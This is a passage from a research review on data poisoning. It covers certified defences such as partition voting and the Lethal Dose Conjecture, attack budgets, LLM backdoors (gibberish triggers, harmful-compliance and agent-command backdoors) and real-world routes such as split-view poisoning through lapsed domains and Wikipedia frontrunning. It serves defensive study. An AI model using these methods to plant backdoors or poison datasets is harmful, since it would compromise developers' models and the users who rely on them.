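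The certificate also helps developers choose training settings. Bose and colleagues chose the learning rate and regularisation for classifying 1s and 7s by weighing the loss without attacks against the certified loss on other pairs of classes, such as 4s and 9s. They also trained a model to predict how helpful or correct people would rate a chatbot's answers. Badly chosen settings left this model vulnerable to adaptive attacks, while better ones lowered the certified loss. The model was a linear one trained on features from BERT, a language model they kept fixed, so the certificate doesn't cover training BERT itself.

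## How much poisoning any accurate learner can tolerate

When the base models were trained from scratch, partition voting protected a typical CIFAR-10 prediction against only about nine poisons. Better proofs might raise that number, but there may also be a limit that no learner can exceed. Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022) propose one in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*.

### The Lethal Dose Conjecture

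The conjecture is that if even the best learner needs $n$ clean samples to classify an input correctly, no learner can tolerate more than about $N/n$ poisons in a training set of $N$ samples. For example, if the best learner needs 1,000 images to recognise a certain photograph as a dog, the limit with 50,000 training images would be on the order of 50 poisons. If it needed only 100 images, the limit would be on the order of 500. The conjecture leaves a constant factor open, so the true limits could be several times higher or lower.

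The formal version concerns a single input $x_0$, whose correct label $y_0$ is the most probable one. The smallest training set from which some learner predicts $y_0$ with at least a fixed probability has $n$ samples. For every learner, an attacker who knows the distribution of the clean data should then be able to make the prediction no better than a random guess by inserting or removing at most a constant times $N/n$ samples on average. Learners that ignore the training data, such as one that always answers "dog", are excluded.

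Intuitively, if a training set of $N$ samples contains $N/n$ poisons, a random draw of $n$ samples contains one poison on average, so a learner that needs $n$ samples can't rely on all of them being clean. Wang and colleagues give a more precise argument. Let $U$ and $V$ be two data distributions that imply different labels for $x_0$, and let $\delta$ be the total variation distance between them. A learner needs at least on the order of $1/\delta$ samples to tell them apart. An attacker can make $N$ samples from $U$ look exactly like samples from $V$ by changing $\delta N$ of them on average. If $1/\delta$ samples are also enough for the learner, then $n$ is about $1/\delta$ and the attack needs about $N/n$ changes.

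Wang and colleagues report proofs for three kinds of task:

- In bijection uncovering, the learner already knows which inputs belong together and only has to learn the names of the $k$ groups. This takes on the order of $k$ samples. An attacker can defeat any learner with on the order of $N/k$ changes, for instance by swapping the labels "dog" and "parrot" throughout.
- In instance memorisation, there are $m$ possible inputs with unrelated labels, so the learner has to see each one. It needs on the order of $m$ samples, and the attacker needs on the order of $N/m$ changes.
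- In Gaussian classification, each class is a round cloud of points, and the clouds differ only in their centres.

The argument from $U$ and $V$ has a gap, because telling two distributions apart can take as many as $1/\delta^2$ samples. Suppose all the samples show the same image, and 51% of them are labelled "dog" and 49% "parrot". A learner that takes the majority label needs about 4,100 samples to be right 90% of the time. Under the conjecture, a learner given a million samples should then tolerate on the order of 240 poisons. But "dog" leads by about 20,000 labels, so the attacker has to insert about that many "parrot" labels to overturn the majority. The discrepancy keeps growing as the two labels approach equal frequency, so no constant factor can explain it. The formal conjecture therefore seems too pessimistic for tasks with noisy labels.

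The proof for Gaussian classes has the same gap. It shows that a learner needs at least on the order of $k/\Delta$ samples, where $\Delta$ is small if the input is almost as close to another class's centre as to its own. The attack in the proof changes on the order of $\Delta N/k$ samples. Near the boundary, a learner needs closer to $k/\Delta^2$ samples, so the attack is larger than the conjectured size.

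Like DPA's certificate, the conjecture lets the attacker choose a new set of poisons for each test input. *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023) points out that the conjecture therefore overestimates indiscriminate attacks.

### Better base learners, larger certificates

Suppose a developer splits 50,000 images into 50 parts of 1,000, and the leading class is ahead by 40 percentage points, or 20 votes. Each poisoned image can reduce that lead by two votes, so the certified radius is about 10. With parts of size $n$ and a fixed percentage lead, the radius is a constant fraction of the number of parts, $N/n$. If the conjecture holds and the base learner is as data-efficient as possible, no defence can beat partition voting by more than a constant factor, though the difference between a factor of two and a factor of ten would still matter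 to a developer.

This suggests that certificates on CIFAR-10 are small mainly because the base models need so much data. Wang and colleagues tested this by training the base models with AutoAugment, a set of stronger image augmentations. On CIFAR-10, the base models reached the same accuracy with half the data, so the developer could use twice as many parts. The vote could then withstand roughly twice as many poisons at similar certified accuracy. On the traffic signs, it could withstand more than three times as many. Wang and colleagues credit the augmentation, but they also trained the new models for 600 or 1,000 epochs instead of 200, with smaller batches and a lower learning rate, so those changes may explain some of the gain.

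Wang and colleagues apply the same reasoning to a defence that outperformed DPA in an earlier comparison. That defence classified images by their nearest neighbours, using fixed, hand-designed features that describe edges and shapes. DPA became about as robust when its base models used a similar method with the same features, so the features had evidently provided the advantage.

### How many parts ImageNet allows

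Wang and Feizi tested how far a large dataset can be split, using the 1,281,167 ImageNet training images shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels. They estimated the usable number of parts with a data-to-complexity ratio, which is the size of the dataset divided by the number of samples a model needs to reach the target accuracy. If a model trained on a quarter of the data is accurate enough, the developer can use four parts. Training one small model on each fraction is much quicker than training every ensemble.

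The table gives top-1 accuracy, the usual measure, and top-100 accuracy, which counts a prediction as correct if the right label is among 100 guesses out of 1,000 classes. The number of parts determines the largest possible radius.

| Parts | Top-1: vote | Top-1: one base model | Top-100: vote | Top-100: one base model | Largest possible radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52.5% | 52.5% | 97.0% | 97.0% | 0 |
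| 3 | 35.9% | 32.9% | 92.7% | 90.9% | 1 |
| 4 | 32.1% | 24.0% | 92.0% | 85.7% | 2 |
| 7 | 26.0% | 18.6% | 88.7% | 81.2% | 3 |
| 9 | 23.6% | 15.4% | 86.9% | 77.3% | 4 |
| 16 | 18.3% | 10.9% | 83.2% | 72.3% | 8 |

The ratio gives a slightly cautious estimate because the vote is more accurate than a single base model. For a top-100 accuracy of 90%, the estimate based on single models allows three parts, while the vote allows four. Wang and Feizi see potential in the small losses on this easier task, but few applications can use 100 guesses. On the ordinary task, certifying against even one poison reduced accuracy by almost a third.

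Smaller networks explain little of the loss of accuracy. The base models in the four-part ensemble were half as wide as the baseline, but a network of that width trained on all the data was still 50.7% accurate. Short training may have lowered the base models' accuracy, though, because every model trained for 20 epochs and those with less data received fewer updates.

### Resistance beyond the certificate

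Wang and Feizi also attacked these ensembles with a simple backdoor. They put a black square in the centre of randomly chosen training images and changed their labels to one target class. With 16 parts, the certificate covers at most eight poisons, but the vote also helped against some much larger attacks.

| Size of the square | Poisons | Success against one model | Success against 16 parts |
|---|---|---|---|
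| 16 × 16 pixels | 32 | 70.3% | 22.5% |
| 16 × 16 pixels | 384 | 98.3% | 97.3% |
| 1 pixel | 1,281 | 67.4% | 0.4% |
| 1 pixel | 3,843 | 80.9% | 2.1% |

Part of the reason is that a base model may need more than one poison to change its vote. But this doesn't explain why an ensemble resists better than a single model, since each part has about the same poisoned fraction as the whole dataset. Wang and Feizi attribute the difference to "poisoning overfitting". With 1,281 poisons and 16 parts, each base model is trained on only about 80 of them. It can memorise those images without learning that the black pixel predicts the target class in new ones.

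The explanation fits the results, but the base models also differed from the single model in width and number of updates, which may have contributed. Wang and Feizi note that voting gives no extra protection against an attack that works equally well on a smaller dataset with the same fraction poisoned. The large square was close to being such an attack at 384 poisons.

### Limits from learning theory

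Learning theorists studied corrupted training data long before deep learning, for example in Kearns and Li's 1993 work on malicious noise. In that setting, the attacker doesn't know which input the learner will have to classify. Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues (2022), in *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning*, assume the attacker knows this input and can replace a fraction $\eta$ of the training set.

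Their result depends on the VC dimension $d$ of the set of rules the learner is trying to learn, which is the largest number of points that the rules can label in every possible way. For two-class tasks in which some rule in the set makes no errors, they prove that the lowest error a learner can guarantee is proportional to $\eta d$. With $d=10$ and 0.1% of the data poisoned, that error is on the order of 1%, and collecting more data doesn't reduce it if the poisoned fraction stays the same. The learner that achieves this splits the data into parts and takes a vote, much like DPA.

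The result agrees with the conjecture. Without an attack, learning to an error of $\epsilon$ takes on the order of $d/\epsilon$ samples in the worst case. Under attack, a learner can reach the same error with a poisoned fraction of about $\epsilon/d$, which is again $N/n$ poisons. But Hanneke and colleagues prove this for the hardest data distribution, while the conjecture covers every task and input. The theorem is also of little use for deep networks, whose VC dimension is usually so large that $\eta d$ exceeds 1.

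If no rule is perfect, for instance because the labels are noisy, the attacker can do more damage. Hanneke and colleagues show that an attacker can force a deterministic learner to make about twice as many errors as the best rule. Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues (2025), in *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning*, prove that randomised learners can limit the additional error to about $\sqrt{d\eta}$, and that no learner can guarantee much less. When $d\eta$ is 1%, this is on the order of 10%. Their learner picks a rule at random, favouring rules with fewer training errors. One version keeps its guarantee even if the attacker sees the random choices in advance. The hardest tasks in the proof are those in which two labels are almost equally likely, so a few poisoned examples can change which label appears more likely.

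### Small groups within the data

Jagielski, Severi and colleagues (2020), in *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks*, prove a related limit for attacks on part of the population. They assume two classes, $k$ separate subpopulations, and a learner that picks one label for each subpopulation using only that subpopulation's samples. The smallest subpopulation has at most $N/k$ of the $N$ samples, so about $N/k$ poisons with the opposite label can overturn its majority. With 50,000 samples and 100 subpopulations, 500 poisons are enough. This number falls as $k$ grows, so more diverse data can make the attack easier.

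Jagielski and colleagues caution that real learners may not make a single decision for a whole subpopulation. In their experiments, some subpopulations were hard to attack, and none fell to 0% accuracy. *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks* (2023) also reports large differences in vulnerability between subpopulations of Adult, a standard tabular dataset, even under stronger attacks.

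Larger models may fit the assumption better. In *Fragile Giants* (2024), Gupta, Lycklama and colleagues extend the theorem to attackers who flip labels in any chosen subpopulation. In 1,626 poisoning experiments on images and text, they found that models with more parameters were more vulnerable. They suggest that large models memorise rare groups and so treat them more independently of the rest of the data.

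### Ways round the limit

Pre-trained features reduce $n$, which raises the limit without contradicting the conjecture. With perfect features, classifying CIFAR-10 would be a case of bijection uncovering with ten groups. The learner would need on the order of ten labelled images, so a training set of 50,000 images could tolerate on the order of 5,000 poisons. Real features are less good but still help considerably, and Levine and Feizi measured a certified radius of 387 flipped labels with shared features. However, a developer who uses pre-trained features has to trust the pre-training data.

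A trusted clean subset helps because the conjecture assumes that the attacker can alter any sample. If the developer has $n$ samples that nobody could have altered, they can train on those alone. A smaller set can still reveal an attack. Jagielski and colleagues suggest a diverse, carefully annotated validation set, but note that the developer must know which subpopulations might be attacked. The guarantee then depends on whoever collects and labels this set.

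The developer can also use the dates of the samples. *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning* (Wang and Feizi, 2023) replaces the poison budget with two limits on time. Earliness is how long before the end of data collection the attack began, and duration is how long it lasted. Within that time the attacker may insert or remove any number of samples. They can delay a clean sample by blocking it and uploading it again later, but they can't date a poisoned sample before the attack began or after it ended.

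Temporal aggregation is a defence in which the developer trains a new base model each month on recent data and lets the latest models vote. Suppose 24 models each use one month of data, and all agree on a prediction. An attack that began six months ago can change only six votes, so the original prediction still wins 18 to six. If each model instead used 12 months of data, poisoned data from a single month could affect 12 models.

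Wang and Feizi tested this by classifying 191,939 HuffPost headlines from 2012 to 2017 into 41 categories. With 24 models each trained on one month of headlines, a sizable share of predictions were provably safe from attacks that began up to 8–11 months earlier or lasted up to 6–9 months. Splitting the data kept clean accuracy close to the 54.1% baseline because news topics change quickly. A single model trained on the latest month did slightly better than one trained on the latest 12.

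These certificates depend on accurate dates, so they fail if an attacker can change a file after its recorded date but before the developer downloads it. An attacker who started more than 24 months ago could also have poisoned the data for every model in the vote. All the models used features from RoBERTa, a pre-trained language model, so the developer has to trust RoBERTa's training data too.

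## How many poisoned samples an attack needs

The Lethal Dose Conjecture describes the best possible learner, but real attackers target ordinary training runs. The number of poisoned samples they need depends mostly on what they want the model to do.

### Budgets by type of attack

Indiscriminate attacks need the most poisoned samples. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* compares them with a simple backdoor on 8,000 training images each from MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. On MNIST, flipping 1,600 labels at random (20%) lowered a logistic regression's accuracy by 7 percentage points and a random forest's by less than one. The backdoor attack put a small white square and a wrong label on 400 images (5%). It succeeded at least 96.7% of the time on every classifier and lowered clean accuracy by at most 0.7 points. The study used one random seed. It tested no smaller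 budgets, so the backdoor may need far fewer than 400 images.

A threshold that Lu, Kamath and Yu derived in 2023 helps to explain the difference. Suppose an attacker wants training to end at particular parameters $\theta_p$. Training stops changing the model only where the gradients of all the samples cancel, so the poisons have to cancel the average gradient $g$ of the clean data at $\theta_p$. Each poison can contribute only a limited amount in the direction that matters. For a linear classifier with $c$ classes, the ratio of poisoned to clean samples must therefore be at least

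$$\tau=\max\left\{\frac{\langle\theta_p,\,g\rangle}{W\big((c-1)/e\big)},\;0\right\}$$

where $W$ is the Lambert function, which solves $We^W=x$. With ten classes the denominator is about 1.10. If $\langle\theta_p,g\rangle$ is 0.011, the attacker needs a ratio of at least 1%, or 500 poisons for 50,000 clean images. Below that ratio, no choice of poisons makes $\theta_p$ a stopping point.

Parameters that ruin overall accuracy fit the clean data badly, so $g$ tends to be large. A backdoored model fits the clean data almost perfectly, so $g$ is close to zero and the threshold is negligible. The threshold is not a certificate, because it rules out only one set of parameters at a time and others might do the same damage with fewer poisons.

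An attacker needs very few poisoned samples to attack an image-text model trained on web data. These models learn to match pictures with their captions, and an attacker can write the captions. In *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, Carlini and Terzis (2022) needed about 300 poisoned pairs in a dataset of 3 million to plant a backdoor, and only three to change the prediction for one chosen image.

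The table compares budgets from several experiments. The success criteria differ, so only the large differences matter.

| Attack | Training set | Poisons | Fraction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random label flips | 8,000 MNIST images | 1,600 | 20% | Accuracy falls by up to 7 points |
| Gradient matching | CIFAR-10 | 500 | 1% | 79% success on images of planes |
| Gradient matching | ImageNet | About 640 | 0.05% | 80% success |
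| Convex polytope, frozen extractor | 500 CIFAR-10 images | 5 | 1% | 88% success |
| Backdoor with a large black square | ImageNet, shrunken images | 32 | 0.0025% | 70% success |
| Targeted attack, image-text model | 3 million pairs | 3 | 0.0001% | Chosen image misclassified |
| Refusal backdoor, selected poisons | About 200 prompts | 4 | 2% | 72% success |

Gradient matching used similar numbers of poisoned images on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, although ImageNet is about 25 times as large. The poisons made up 10% of one class on CIFAR-10 but about half of one class on ImageNet, so the comparison doesn't show that success depends on the number of poisons rather than their share of the data.

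When an attack uses only a few poisoned samples, the choice of samples can matter as much as their number. *Pick Your Poison* built a poison set for the refusal backdoor one sample at a time, always adding the sample that helped most. The success rate was zero with two poisons, 33% with three and 76% with four. It was also zero with four copies of the best single sample. In another test, two poisoned shopping sessions made a web-shopping agent buy a chosen expensive item in 91% of trials when a user asked for sneakers. The best of 750 random pairs of sessions reached 84%, so careful selection added little in that case.

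### Some targets are much easier than others

Most success rates for targeted attacks are averages over randomly chosen targets. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, examined how success varies between targets. They ran gradient matching on 100 CIFAR-10 images of planes, trying all nine wrong labels for each image and training eight victim models per attack. The attacker knew the architecture, the training recipe and the clean data, and could alter 1% of the training set.

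The average success rate was 79%, but few individual attacks were close to it. In 59% of the 900 combinations of image and wrong label, the attack worked on all eight victims. In another 17%, it worked on fewer than 40% of the victims. An attacker who can choose among several targets will therefore do better than the average, while one who needs a particular image misclassified may do much worse.

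Xu and colleagues then looked for ways to predict the difficulty without running an attack. Their main measure, ergodic prediction accuracy (EPA), is how often a model classifies the target correctly during clean training, averaged over all epochs and many random initial weights. For planes, attacks succeeded 47% of the time on the 50 images with the highest EPA and 94% on the 50 with the lowest.

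Some of this gap is probably not due to poisoning, because clean models usually misclassify images with a very low EPA anyway. For example, a car that clean models classified correctly less than 3% of the time counts as extremely easy to poison. When Xu and colleagues compared wrong labels, they removed combinations that the clean model already misclassified in the attacker's favour, but they apparently did not do this when they compared images by EPA.

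Their fine-tuning experiment avoids this problem because all the clean models classified every target correctly at the end of training. The victim trained a new last layer on 2,500 CIFAR-10 images, so the 1% budget was 25 poisons. Bullseye polytope succeeded on 95% of the low-EPA targets and 50% of the high-EPA ones. For feature collision, the rates were 28% and 1%. This is better evidence that targets differ in how hard they are to poison.

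EPA is much less useful for ordinary targets than for extreme ones. Among 200 randomly chosen targets from one class, its correlation with the success of gradient matching was only −0.14, so it accounted for about 2% of the variation. For bullseye polytope, it was −0.51. On TinyImageNet, EPA failed altogether, and in one test the images with the lowest EPA were the hardest to poison. Xu and colleagues suspect that the models had not learned the 200 classes well enough for their behaviour during training to be informative.

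Two other measures depend on which wrong label the attacker wants. The *poisoning distance* is the smallest single gradient step that makes a clean model give the target that label, and the second measure is the threshold $\tau$, computed at the parameters reached by that step. For each of the ten true classes, Xu and colleagues compared the easiest wrong label to induce with the hardest. Each measure ranked the two correctly in eight classes. The average thresholds corresponded to roughly 20 to 170 poisons, well below the 500 the attacker had.

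In a test with ten targets in each group, increasing the number of poisoned images from 500 to 2,500 raised the success rate on hard (high-EPA) targets only from 64% to 73%. On easy (low-EPA) targets, 50 poisoned images were enough for a 70% success rate. A defender who bases a safety margin on the average target would therefore underestimate the risk to the most exposed ones.

Xu and colleagues recommend testing attacks on the hardest targets, which they call a worst-case evaluation. These targets are the worst case for the attacker, so finding how few poisoned samples could do harm requires testing the easiest targets that a clean model still classifies correctly.

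### Whether the count grows with the dataset

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether an attacker needs more poisoned documents as a language model's training set grows, in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The team came mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, using about 20 tokens per parameter. They also trained the two smaller models on half and twice as much text. Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions. They trained each combination with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

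The backdoor made a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. With 250 poisoned documents, it worked on every model size tested, but with 100 it failed. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the training text for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the largest, so the required fraction fell by a factor of more than 20.

Model size and dataset size mostly grew together in this experiment. Larger models learn from fewer examples, which might have offset a need for more poisoned samples in larger datasets. The runs with half and twice as much text varied dataset size independently of model size, but only over a fourfold range.

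The supervised fine-tuning experiments are a stronger test because Souly and colleagues used the same model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, while increasing the dataset from 1,000 to 100,000 samples. Each poisoned sample paired a harmful request containing a trigger with a compliant answer. An equal number of harmful requests without the trigger were paired with refusals, and the rest of the data was harmless. When the samples were in random order, the attack's success depended almost entirely on the number of poisoned samples.

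Souly and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's public interface to add a backdoor that made the model answer in German. Between 50 and 90 poisoned samples were enough for the attack to succeed more than 80% of the time, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 samples. The share of the data that had to be poisoned therefore fell from 5–9% in the smallest dataset to 0.05–0.09% in the largest.

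The required count may still rise slightly. For the Llama experiments, Souly and colleagues fitted the success rate $A$ to the number of poisons $b$ and the dataset size $n$:

$$A=0.86\,n^{-0.86^{\,b}}$$

According to this formula, an 80% success rate takes about 30 poisoned samples among 1,000 and 34 among 100,000. Souly and colleagues warn that other formulas could fit about as well, so this one shouldn't be used for much larger datasets.

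How the model was trained mattered far more than the amount of clean data. With 1,000 samples, lowering GPT-3.5-turbo's learning rate by a factor of 16 raised the required number of poisons from 20 to 90. For Llama, poisons placed only at the start of fine-tuning mostly failed, because the clean data that followed weakened the backdoor. Poisons placed only at the end worked if there were at least about 100 and the learning rate stayed constant, but not if the learning rate shrank towards zero.

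How networks train may explain the near-constant count. Each update uses one batch, so one poison in a batch of 32 makes up 1/32 of the samples behind that update, however large the dataset is. Extra clean data adds updates without poisons, but these do little to correct the model's response to the trigger because their samples don't contain it. Souly and colleagues suggest that a backdoor needs a certain number of updates that include poisons. In a separate test, they resumed the pre-training of a 6.9-billion-parameter model, and putting more poisons in each batch raised the total number of poisons needed.

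This would also explain why, in *Pick Your Poison*, doubling the clean data stopped the attacks completely only when every update used the whole training set. In that case, the extra data halved the poisons' share of each update.

*Homeopathic Learning* (2026) describes fine-tuning experiments in which adding clean data to a fixed set of poisons could strengthen their effect. Unrelated clean data made no difference in some tests, and with 500 poisons, more clean data weakened the effect. The smallest number of poisons that worked was about one per batch. If every attack needed that many, the number of poisons would have to grow with the number of batches, but Souly and colleagues' backdoors worked with far fewer than one per batch.

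General damage does seem to depend on the fraction. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, pre-trained language models on text with a controlled fraction $\epsilon$ of poison and compared them with clean models. The increase in perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts clean text, roughly followed

$$\Delta\approx C\epsilon^{a}$$

If the number of poisoned samples stays fixed, more clean data lowers the poisoned fraction $\epsilon$ and therefore the damage. How quickly the damage falls depends on $a$, which varied with model size and training time.

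In a simple theory, $a$ would be 2. Poisoning moves the parameters by an amount proportional to $\epsilon$, and the loss is flat at its minimum, so the damage grows as $\epsilon^2$. Halder and colleagues measured exponents that were not whole numbers, and they show that such exponents can arise if rare, extreme samples carry much of the useful information. In their solvable model, $q$ describes how rare the extremes are. The exponent is $q/(q+2)$ when the number of parameters grows in proportion to the data, and $2-2/q$ when data is plentiful. For $q=3$, cutting the poisoned fraction to a tenth reduces the damage by a factor of about 4 in the first case and 22 in the second. They present the link between this model and real language models as a hypothesis.

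The evidence is good that backdoors with a rare trigger need a nearly constant number of poisoned samples as the training set grows, because clean data does little to counteract them. The same may not be true of clean-label attacks on a particular image. Clean training sets contain correctly labelled images similar to the target, so more clean data could directly counteract the attack.

### More complex behaviour and later training

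*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that the 250-document result doesn't show that 250 documents could make a leading model secretly send out data, because producing gibberish is a simple behaviour and 13 billion parameters is small beside the largest current models. Souly and colleagues also leave open whether more complex behaviour needs more poisoned documents.

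Developers usually train a language model further before release, and this can remove a backdoor. Souly and colleagues tested this on the German-language backdoor by fine-tuning poisoned models on German questions with English answers. Between 50 and 100 such samples greatly weakened the backdoor in GPT-3.5-turbo, and 2,000 almost eliminated it in the 6.9-billion-parameter model. The test favoured the developer, because the extra training targeted the exact behaviour the attacker had planted.

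Results from 2026 are mixed. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) planted a more complex backdoor that made a command-line agent run an attacker's command. They poisoned 0.1% of a 100-billion-token pre-training set, then trained the models further with clean supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning. With a trigger that can occur naturally in file paths, the 4-billion-parameter model ran the command at least once in 32 attempts for 93% of test prompts. The rate was 52% for the 1.7-billion-parameter model and 13% for the 0.6-billion-parameter model. With an artificial trigger, the rate for the largest model was only 10.5%.

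All three models trained on the same amount of text, so larger models were more vulnerable to the same number of poisoned tokens. But 0.1% of that text is about 100 million tokens, over 200 times as many as in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents. Some attacks still succeeded at a poisoning rate of 0.0005%, or about 500,000 tokens, although Hu and colleagues trained only one model per setting at the lower rates. They did not vary the size of the dataset, so the experiment doesn't show whether this backdoor also needs a constant number of poisoned samples.

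In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), poisoning 2% of the refusal examples used for supervised fine-tuning produced a backdoor with a success rate above 90%, but clean preference training afterwards deactivated it. The two results differ in the behaviour, the trigger and the stage of training at which the attacker acted, so we can't tell which of these explains the different outcomes.

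### Attack budgets beside certified radii

The table lists some of these attack budgets alongside the certificates from partition voting. In the first three rows, at least half the test inputs have a certified radius equal to or larger than the one shown.

| Task | Demonstrated attack | Certificate | Clean accuracy of the certified model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Backdoor: 400 of 8,000 images (5%) | 509 insertions or deletions (0.85% of 60,000) | 93.4% |
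| CIFAR-10, trained from scratch | Gradient matching: 500 altered images (1%), or 50 for easy targets (0.1%) | 9 insertions or deletions (0.018%) | 70.2% |
| CIFAR-10, fixed features | Bullseye polytope: 25 altered images of 2,500 (1%) | 392 flipped labels (0.8% of 50,000) | 89.0% |
| ImageNet | Gradient matching: about 640 altered images (0.05%); backdoor: 32 images (0.0025%) | At most 8 insertions or deletions (0.0006%) | 18.3% |
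| Fine-tuned language model | Backdoor: 50–90 of up to 100,000 samples | At most 10 poisons with 20 models | Not comparable |

On CIFAR-10, the usual attack budget is more than 50 times the certified radius, but they measure different things. A certificate covers every attack up to its radius, while a demonstrated attack shows only that one method worked against one undefended training recipe, which the attacker often knew in full. A better attack might need fewer poisons, and the certified model might withstand many more than its radius, as the 16-part ImageNet ensemble did with the one-pixel backdoor.

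Certified radii and attack sizes are also counted in different units. An altered image can count as two changes, so covering 500 altered CIFAR-10 images could take a radius of 1,000. The certificate for fixed features covers only flipped labels, so it doesn't apply to the bullseye polytope attack, which flips none. On MNIST, the certified radius is larger than the number of backdoor poisons, but the certificate doesn't cover test images with a trigger.

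The median also hides differences between test images. An image's certified radius is large when base models trained on different data agree, and its EPA is high when differently initialised models agree throughout training. The images with the largest radii are therefore probably among the hardest to attack, and the easiest targets may have little or no certified protection.

If backdoors need a near-constant number of poisons, collecting more data could help a developer who uses partition voting. With parts of a fixed size, more data means more parts and a higher limit on the certified radius. But a language model developer would need to train at least 500 models to certify against 250 inserted documents. The largest run in Souly and colleagues' study used 260 billion tokens. Split among 500 models, that would leave about 520 million tokens each, enough for only 26 million parameters at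 20 tokens per parameter.

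## How attackers reach training data and what it costs them

In most of the experiments described so far, the researchers put the poisons into the training set themselves. An outside attacker has to get them there, which requires access to the data and a way past the developer's filters. The attacker also needs computation and knowledge of the victim, and must wait until someone trains a model on the data and releases it.

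### What published attacks leave out

Papers on poisoning usually leave out the cost of gaining access to training data. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) cites dozens of papers that assume the attacker can already modify the training set, including those on feature collision, MetaPoison and gradient matching. In a typical CIFAR-10 test, the experimenter edits 500 of the training images without addressing how an outsider would gain control of them.

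Papers differ more in how much they assume the attacker knows. Xu and colleagues assumed the attacker had the victim's architecture, training recipe and clean data, while simple backdoors need almost none of this. Papers report computation more carefully than any other resource an attack needs, and attacks on image classifiers now need little of it.

Most experiments also skip curation, the filtering that developers apply to raw data before training. Souly and colleagues put their 250 poisoned documents directly into the training text, bypassing any filter. *Winter Soldier* (2025) plants hidden behaviour in a language model through optimised pre-training text. A standard quality classifier rated all of its poisons as low quality, so filtering could have removed them. The researchers had not tried to disguise the poisons, and a more careful attacker might get them past the classifier.

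Unlike an experimenter, who can train the victim model as soon as the poisons are ready, a real attacker has to keep the poisoned files in place until somebody collects them, and can't check the result until the developer releases a model. Later training may also weaken the attack. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, trained language models on text that favoured one company over a competitor, then fine-tuned them on clean data. The smallest model, with 65 million parameters, kept about 40% of the bias, while one with 709 million parameters kept less than 15%.

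### Two weaknesses in web-scale datasets

Carlini and colleagues asked whether an outsider could get poisons into a large public dataset. For reasons of storage, privacy or copyright, maintainers often publish only a list of web addresses with a caption or label for each image, and everyone who uses the dataset downloads the images from the original sites. The image at an address can change after the maintainer has looked at it, a weakness that Carlini and colleagues call split-view poisoning. Domain registrations often lapse, and whoever registers a lapsed name can choose what its addresses return.

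Their other attack, frontrunning, affects datasets made from periodic snapshots of pages that anyone can edit, such as Wikipedia. Volunteers often revert vandalism within minutes, but an edit that is live when the snapshot is taken stays in it permanently. Carlini and colleagues found the timing of Wikipedia's snapshots predictable enough that an attacker could have poisoned an estimated 6.5% of English articles. The median for other languages was 8.2%. They stress that blocks and limits on editing would probably keep an attacker below these figures.

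The paper's best-known figure is the price of split-view poisoning. At 2023 prices, an attacker could buy lapsed domains that hosted 0.01% of the images in either LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two collections of captioned images, for no more than $60 a year. For LAION-400M, that is about 40,000 images at roughly a seventh of a cent each.

However, $60 buys only the cheapest images, and the attacker can't change their captions. To test a useful attack, Carlini and colleagues looked for images in LAION-400M whose captions already suited the attacker's goal and whose domains cost at most $1,000 in total. They replaced 1,000 of these images in their own copy of the dataset and trained a model on it. The attack changed the classification of a chosen image 60% of the time. Carlini and Terzis had earlier found that three poisoned pairs were enough, but in their work the attacker wrote the captions and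 the dataset was less than a hundredth of the size. Up to $1,000 is therefore a better estimate than $60 of what a targeted attack would have cost.

The figures also depend on a dataset's age. About 0.7% of the images in LAION-400M, published in 2021, were on lapsed domains. For PubFig, a 2010 dataset of celebrity faces used to train supervised classifiers, the share was 6.5%. New datasets are also vulnerable, because domains can lapse while the data is being collected. An attacker could have bought control of 0.1% of COYO-700M for $1,000 on the day it was released.

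### How they measured this without causing harm

Split-view poisoning reaches only people who download a dataset after the attacker has taken over a domain. To find out how many people were still downloading such datasets, Carlini and colleagues bought six lapsed domains for each of ten datasets and recorded incoming requests for a year. Their server answered every image request with a "not found" error, so the purchase did not change anyone's training data. They also posted an explanation on the home page, with an offer to return the domain to its former owner.

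The server received about 15 million requests a month, many of them from ordinary web crawlers. Carlini and colleagues counted a download only if a single internet address requested at least 90% of the dataset's images on their domains and at least half of its requests to those domains were for images in the dataset. By this strict test, they found more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. LAION-400M had at least ten such downloads a month.

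The researchers estimated the chance of successfully poisoning Wikipedia from public records of past snapshots and of how long editors had taken to revert earlier changes. They made no edits themselves, so the estimate is less accurate than a live trial would be. They also searched two of the image datasets for signs that someone had already used lapsed domains to plant poisoned data, and found none.

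### Fixes and what remains

Cryptographic hashes prevent split-view poisoning. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file, and altering the file changes the hash. The dataset's maintainer publishes a hash for each image, and the user's software discards any download that doesn't match. After Carlini and colleagues contacted the maintainers, six of the ten datasets added hashes, and the most popular download tool gained an option to check them.

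Websites often resize or recompress their images for harmless reasons, which changes the images' hashes. Of 3.3 million images in the Conceptual Captions dataset from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. A user who requires a match therefore loses two thirds of the dataset. Fingerprints that tolerate small changes would keep more images, but an attacker can design poisons to match them.

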